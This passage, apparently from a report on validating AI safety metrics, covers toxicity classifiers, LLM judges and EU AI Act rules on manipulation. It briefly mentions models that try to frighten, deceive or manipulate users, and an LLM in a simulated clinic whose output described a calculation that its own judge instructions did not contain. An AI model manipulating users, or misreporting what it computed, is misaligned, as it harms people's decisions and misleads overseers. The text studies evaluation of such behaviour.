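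Twenty interventions would be too few to estimate the squared correlation precisely. If the observed value were 0.6 and measurement were perfect, the 95% interval would run from about 0.25 to 0.82, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for 200 interventions. Google DeepMind's manipulation study counted manipulative cues in only one domain, so its comparison of two ways of instructing the model supplies one data point. Twenty experiments would cost $38 million if each cost as much as the laboratory trial with biology novices. Cheap online experiments are therefore the most likely place to start, though their outcomes are milder than the harms developers worry about.

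A surrogate metric still needs checking after it passes validation. Once a developer releases models based on the metric alone, it stops collecting outcomes for those releases and can't notice if the relationship between the metric and outcomes changes. Schultzberg recommends running full experiments on a random fraction of the changes that the metric would have approved. Safety teams could do this in a controlled study before wide release, so that the audit doesn't expose the public to a potentially harmful model.

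The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence offers a precedent for the standard of proof. Weir and Taylor report that it asks companies for evidence that a surrogate predicts the final outcome and for an estimate of the uncertainty. No comparable evidence appears to exist for any of the safety metrics described so far.

### Reducing an automatic toxicity score

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) was an early warning about relying on an automatic score. The researchers tried to make a language model less toxic by filtering its training data, filtering its output and steering it as it generated text. They scored the results with Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments. Given 25 tries at a toxic prompt, the original model produced at least one toxic continuation 87% of the time. The strongest combination of methods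 cut this to 8%.

People then rated 300 continuations for each version of the model. On average, human and automatic scores fell together, so the classifier was a reasonable substitute for human ratings when comparing methods. But after strong detoxification, people judged most of the continuations with high automatic scores to be harmless. Many were about minorities. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

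The false alarms arise partly because a classifier's precision falls as toxic texts become rarer, even if the classifier itself gets no worse. With so many false alarms, lowering the toxicity score further may bring little benefit. Welbl and colleagues also found that filtering made the model worse at predicting every kind of text they tested, with the largest losses for text about marginalised groups and for African American English. A profile showing toxicity beside these losses would have revealed the trade-off, which can't be seen from the toxicity score alone.

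A newer classifier has a similar problem. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026), researchers edited a model's weights to stop it giving unsafe answers. In English, the classifier's count of unsafe answers fell from 84 to 7, while the human count fell from 88 to 3. At least four of the classifier's seven remaining flags were therefore false alarms, even though it agreed with the human raters on 96% of answers. The classifier could show that the edit worked, but it would be a poor guide for comparing the safety of two edited models.

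Automated metrics can also underestimate harm. In *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), researchers trained models that handle images and text to unlearn harmful content, and a safety classifier then missed most of the outputs that people considered unsafe.

### How the purpose decides which component governs

When two components disagree, which one to rely on depends on the decision being made. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, call this adequacy for purpose. They argue that a tool should be assessed by how well it suits a particular user, aim and set of circumstances, and that a judge validated for one task needs validating again for another.

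Manipulation is a good example. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

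A count of manipulative remarks provides evidence about the technique, and an experiment with participants can show whether people's decisions changed. Neither shows that the harm was significant, which depends on what people stood to lose. A breach requires all the conditions to be met, so a regulator needs evidence on each, and a high score on one can't make up for the absence of another. But the words "reasonably likely" mean that the regulator doesn't have to wait until someone is hurt.

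Automated tests run before release measure only what the model does, and significant harm may take months to appear. It therefore makes sense for a developer to fix a model that often tries to frighten or deceive people, even if nobody has shown that the attempts work. A high score for such attempts can justify delaying a release without being enough to prove a breach of Article 5. A low score wouldn't clear the developer if a few remarks from the model were enough to make people in debt take out ruinous loans.

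### What a validation report should state

Chehbouni and colleagues offer 45 questions for people who use LLM judges, grouped into five "cards" on the context, the evaluation criteria, the trial stage, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge itself. They note that developers usually validate a judge by correlating its scores with some reference, which covers only one aspect of validity. Drawing on their questions and on the work of Clegg and colleagues, a report on a safety metric should state:

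- the decision the metric will inform, who will make it, and what could go wrong if the score is misleading;
- which component of harm the metric measures, how the developer defines it, and which components it leaves out;
- where the scoring criteria came from, whose values they reflect, and whether anyone has validated them for this use;
- the model, version, date and full instructions of any LLM judge, along with the alternatives the developer tried;
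- how well the metric matches a human measure of the same component, with separate results for each kind of harm and the uncertainty of each;
- how the developer combines components, who chose the weights and when, and at what weights the ranking would change;
- which failures cap the score or send a case to a person;
- when the developer will validate the metric again or retire it.

The report should also say which figures a program calculated and which an LLM estimated. In the simulated clinic, the LLM's output described calculating coverage by dividing the number of matched risks by the total, but the instructions it had written for the judge did not include that formula. Clegg and colleagues want such calculations done by ordinary code that an auditor can trace. They also question whether vague criteria such as "factually supported" belong in a safety score.

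The cards don't cover whether the components should correlate, or whether changes in the metric predict changes in a slower outcome. A developer can address both points in a few sentences. For a compliance metric, it might write that the score measures how often the model agrees to dangerous requests, that it gives little information about whether the answers would work, and that nobody has tested whether lowering it reduces injuries. The paper doesn't test whether filling in the cards leads to better evaluations.
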